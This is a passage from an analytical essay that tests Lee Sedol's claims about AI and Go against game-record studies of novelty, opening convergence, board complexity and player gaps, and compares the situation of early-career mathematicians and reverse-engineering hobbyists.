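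## What game records and other professionals show

One reading of Lee Sedol's 2024 remark is that originality itself has faded. This can be tested against game records, since players have kept them for centuries and a program can now grade every move. The records mostly count against it, except in the opening, where players have copied AI heavily.

### More new moves, and better ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. To measure decision quality, they had KataGo choose its own best move in each position and compared the two moves' estimated chances of winning:

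decision quality = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

To measure move novelty, they found the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A higher figure means the players departed from earlier games sooner.

Suppose the first nine moves of a game all occur, in the same order, in some earlier game, and White's 10th move makes the sequence new. The game's novelty score is then 60 − 10 = 50. If KataGo estimates White's chance of winning at 52.5% after that move and 54% after its own top choice (both percentages are invented), the decision quality of White's move is 100 − (54 − 52.5) = 98.5%. The novelty and quality scores are calculated independently of each other.

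Decision quality was fairly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty had been declining, because as more games are recorded, it takes more moves to depart from all of them, but it jumped after AI arrived. Before AI, a game's first new move scored about 0.61 percentage points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to less than a tenth of a point.

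Shin and colleagues tested whether players were only memorising what the programs showed them. The improvement remained when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21, and it rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The jump in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from AI games to the collection, treating them as if they had been played before 2016.

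These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they can't show how much of the novelty came from people. A player who copies KataGo's second choice, or another program's first, counts as departing from KataGo. At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals have seen while studying with AI at home. Because the scores are based on KataGo's evaluations, a player who learns to judge moves as KataGo does will score better almost by definition. Those evaluations are still the best available, since KataGo is much stronger than any human.

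Better evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from South Korea, where men must do military service. Professionals who were serving could play at most one match a month and had little contact with Go programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares them with professionals who had access. The quality of the two groups' decisions diverged significantly only after open-source programs appeared, not in the months after AlphaGo's win. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the gap, because service had not noticeably hurt players' decisions before AlphaGo. Professionals apparently learned little from seeing AlphaGo beat Lee until they could analyze their own positions with a program.

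### The same few openings

Opening moves give more support to Lee's complaint about studying from an answer sheet. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined joseki, the standard corner patterns that players had developed over centuries as fair exchanges for both sides, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a joseki as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board.

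Before the first public release of a strong program, Leela, in February 2017, the four most common patterns in a year made up 8–13% of those professionals played. Afterwards the top four's share reached 37%. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never occurred before, and it soon accounted for 18.7%. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

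The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because AI doesn't explain its moves, only very strong players understand them well enough to use them. A simpler explanation is that top players have more at stake and prepare more thoroughly.

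This finding is compatible with the rise in novelty. A corner pattern that AI discovered in 2017 was new the first time somebody played it and standard a year later. The studies also count different things. With 20 patterns available in each of four corners, there are 160,000 combinations before anyone varies the order of play, so a game can follow a new sequence while using only popular patterns.

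AI's effect looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, traced the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, after the internet had merged many small groups of players into a few large ones. Variety rose moderately when AI arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Young Japanese professionals changed the opening far more in the early 1930s. However, two moves leave little room for copying or invention, so Beheim's result doesn't contradict the convergence in the corners.

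AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, also settled on openings that people already used. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human effort had been on the right track. This might have consoled Lee, since it means that the people who built the tradition he learned as an art had discovered much of what a far stronger player would find alone.

After the opening, players have to work out their moves themselves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the separate fights on a board depend on one another. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at random, note which pairs of groups or contested areas gain or lose together, and repeat this with other stones. They link those pairs, more strongly if the two are close to each other. "Tension" is the largest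 eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, and it is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

Tension in professional games was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level since. Players now leave more of the board unresolved, which is hardly timid or mechanical play. General improvement doesn't explain the change, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. But the paper's title overstates AI's role, because something else must have started the rise. It began eight years before AlphaGo's win, when the best programs were still much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them.

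Cerioli and colleagues also found that in games that are still close, professionals make almost no errors of three points or more in the first 40 moves, but nearly 15% of their moves around moves 170 to 190 are errors of that size. *The dual edges of AI* adds that professionals now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later stages. These findings fit Lee's September 2026 remark that people have begun to play a human kind of Go again, if the human part now starts after the opening. The corner data end in 2021, so it is unknown whether professionals have also stopped copying in the corners.

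### Gaps between players

Lee also said in 2026 that lower-ranked professionals now almost never beat the top ones, because the top players understand AI better. Research only partly supports this. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 749,190 moves, found that players of all levels improved but that weaker ones gained more at the margin, which should have narrowed the gap.

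Both could still be right. How often the better player wins depends on how large their advantage is relative to how much both players' form varies from game to game. The same study found that players made fewer and smaller errors after AI. If the top player now rarely blunders, a weaker opponent gets fewer lucky wins, even if the average gap between them has shrunk. Checking this would require win rates between ranks before and after 2017, which neither study by Choi's group reports.

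The clearer division is by age, with young players improving more than older ones, and considerably more according to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) in *Computers and chess masters*. Something similar may have happened in shogi, or Japanese chess. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI narrowed differences in natural ability among players of the same age, while win rates kept falling with age. It suggests that players left active competition earlier as a result.

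In March 2019, Lee cited the difficulty of beating young players as a reason to retire. If programs helped young players most, AI was making these opponents harder to beat. But this reason may also have been separate from AI, since players in their thirties were losing to younger ones long before AlphaGo.

### What people admire, and whether they still play

All these researchers measured how people play, whereas Lee was probably talking about what people admire, and the two can differ. Move 37 is the most admired move of his match, but in KataGo's evaluation of that game, which Cerioli and colleagues include, AlphaGo's winning chances jump most at move 50. People remember move 37 for its originality, whether or not it decided the game.

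Beheim gives a good example of the standing that champions have lost. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a certain eighth move was becoming popular and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, singled it out as poor, and it vanished from professional play. It's hard to imagine any player's word having that effect now. But this is the loss of authority that Lee described in August 2026, which is different from people losing their awe at creativity.

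There is little direct evidence about admiration. Researchers who build chess-playing language models surveyed chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026). Sixty percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened the differences in style between players, and 70% said that style would lose its meaning if chess were ever completely solved. The researchers already held the first view, which motivated their project, and a single survey can't show a change over time. Still, the results suggest that many people who know a game well see less individuality in it than before, which could reduce their awe even if players were making more new moves. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on people creating things with AI, reports that people rate their own creative abilities lower when they work with it, which is closer to Lee's experience than to his audience's.

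The game's popularity might serve as a rough substitute, since people who had stopped admiring Go players would presumably watch and play less. Lee wrote in 2024 that Go had become more popular in South Korea after the match, and Beheim writes that more people play it than ever before, but neither gives figures for the country. There are too few dated figures on South Korean players, academies and university Go programmes to support a claim in either direction. In an interview that 서울신문 published in August 2026, Shin Jin-seo named reviving the Go world as one of his goals, which suggests he does not think it is thriving. Even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to AI, because South Korea has far fewer children than it used to and they have many other games to play.

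### Professionals who carried on

Lee's brother, who still competes, trains with AI and talks about closing the gap with it. Shin has made this the centre of his career. The day after he beat KataGo with two handicap stones, he told the newspaper Busan Ilbo that he didn't think he had won. He said the most valuable result was the conviction that the gap can be narrowed. The headline makes the slightly bigger claim that he was convinced he had narrowed it. He said games without a handicap were still too hard and that a human doing their best could barely hold out. He had chosen the two-stone handicap himself, and the match felt insurmountable at first, but his confidence grew as he prepared.

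Shin and Lee agree almost completely about the facts. Both think no human can win an even game, but Shin still finds plenty to work for. He uses AI to study opponents and find weaknesses. He told 서울신문 that memorising "blue spots", the moves a program marks as best, isn't enough, and that players have to work things out in their own way. Lee also stresses understanding AI's moves, but he sees having to follow them as a loss, while Shin sees it as a normal part of getting better.

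Age probably explains some of the difference. Shin was born in 2000 and reached the top after AlphaGo, so he was never a top player at a time when humans were still better than machines, as Lee was. There is also a selection effect, because players who found the game pointless after 2016 were more likely to quit, and journalists mostly interview those who stayed and did well. Shin's example shows that a champion can accept a stronger machine, but it is little evidence of how many players can.

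Lee wasn't alone in his doubts. *AI: Friend or Foe?* is the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, written by a former professional who organised the 2016 match, presumably Lee Hajin. She writes that strong AI has forced players to rethink what professionals are for. If a program can reveal the ultimate strategy, she asks, why should anyone give their life to studying Go? She adds that AlphaGo inspired professionals with new strategies and revived unfashionable old techniques. Her question, like Lee's doubts, rests on the idea that a professional's purpose is to discover how Go should be played. It is much less troubling for someone who plays to beat other people or to entertain spectators.

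### Mathematicians and hobby programmers

By late 2026, some mathematicians were describing something like what Lee had warned parents about in 2024. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the figure might have been higher a few weeks later.

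Like Lee, these people had spent years on a difficult skill, then watched a machine quickly become very good at it. But they are at the start of their careers, and most never expected to be the best in the world. A lower chance of staying could mean that they expect fewer jobs or want the job less. Only wanting the job less resembles what happened to Lee, whose place in the profession was safe. Expecting fewer jobs is closer to his worry about his daughter. People who were already anxious may also have been more willing to answer.

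The mathematicians closest to Lee's position are the 25 Fields medallists who signed a declaration on 11 September 2026. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026) accepts that AI can now solve major problems. It argues that solving problems was only ever a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Similarly, Lee once looked to beautiful play for what is special about people, and now looks to conviction and philosophy.

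The medallists have the stronger case, because mathematicians have long valued a proof for what it explains, and many are unhappy with one that nobody can follow. In Go, understanding the game deeply doesn't make up for losing. But mathematicians are worse off in another way. Shin can win a tournament next week whatever KataGo does, whereas once AI has proved a theorem, nobody can be the first to prove it. A young mathematician who had hoped to do so can still study the proof, simplify it or build on it.

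The hobbyists of decomp.dev had a similar loss. They rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that the site announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. In one way, this case is the closest of these to Lee's, since his loss wasn't about pay either, and nothing stopped the volunteers from carrying on by hand. But the volunteers lost a reason to work together, whereas Lee lost the hope of leading his field. The code is also useful whoever writes it, so anyone who mainly wanted the finished code is better off now.

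Go tournaments exist to find the best human, and players can't consult a program during them, so a stronger machine doesn't make the contest unnecessary. The hobbyists lacked this protection. They could agree to rebuild a game without AI, but they would know that someone else might use it to finish in a fraction of the time. Lee stopped playing even though he still had human-only tournaments.
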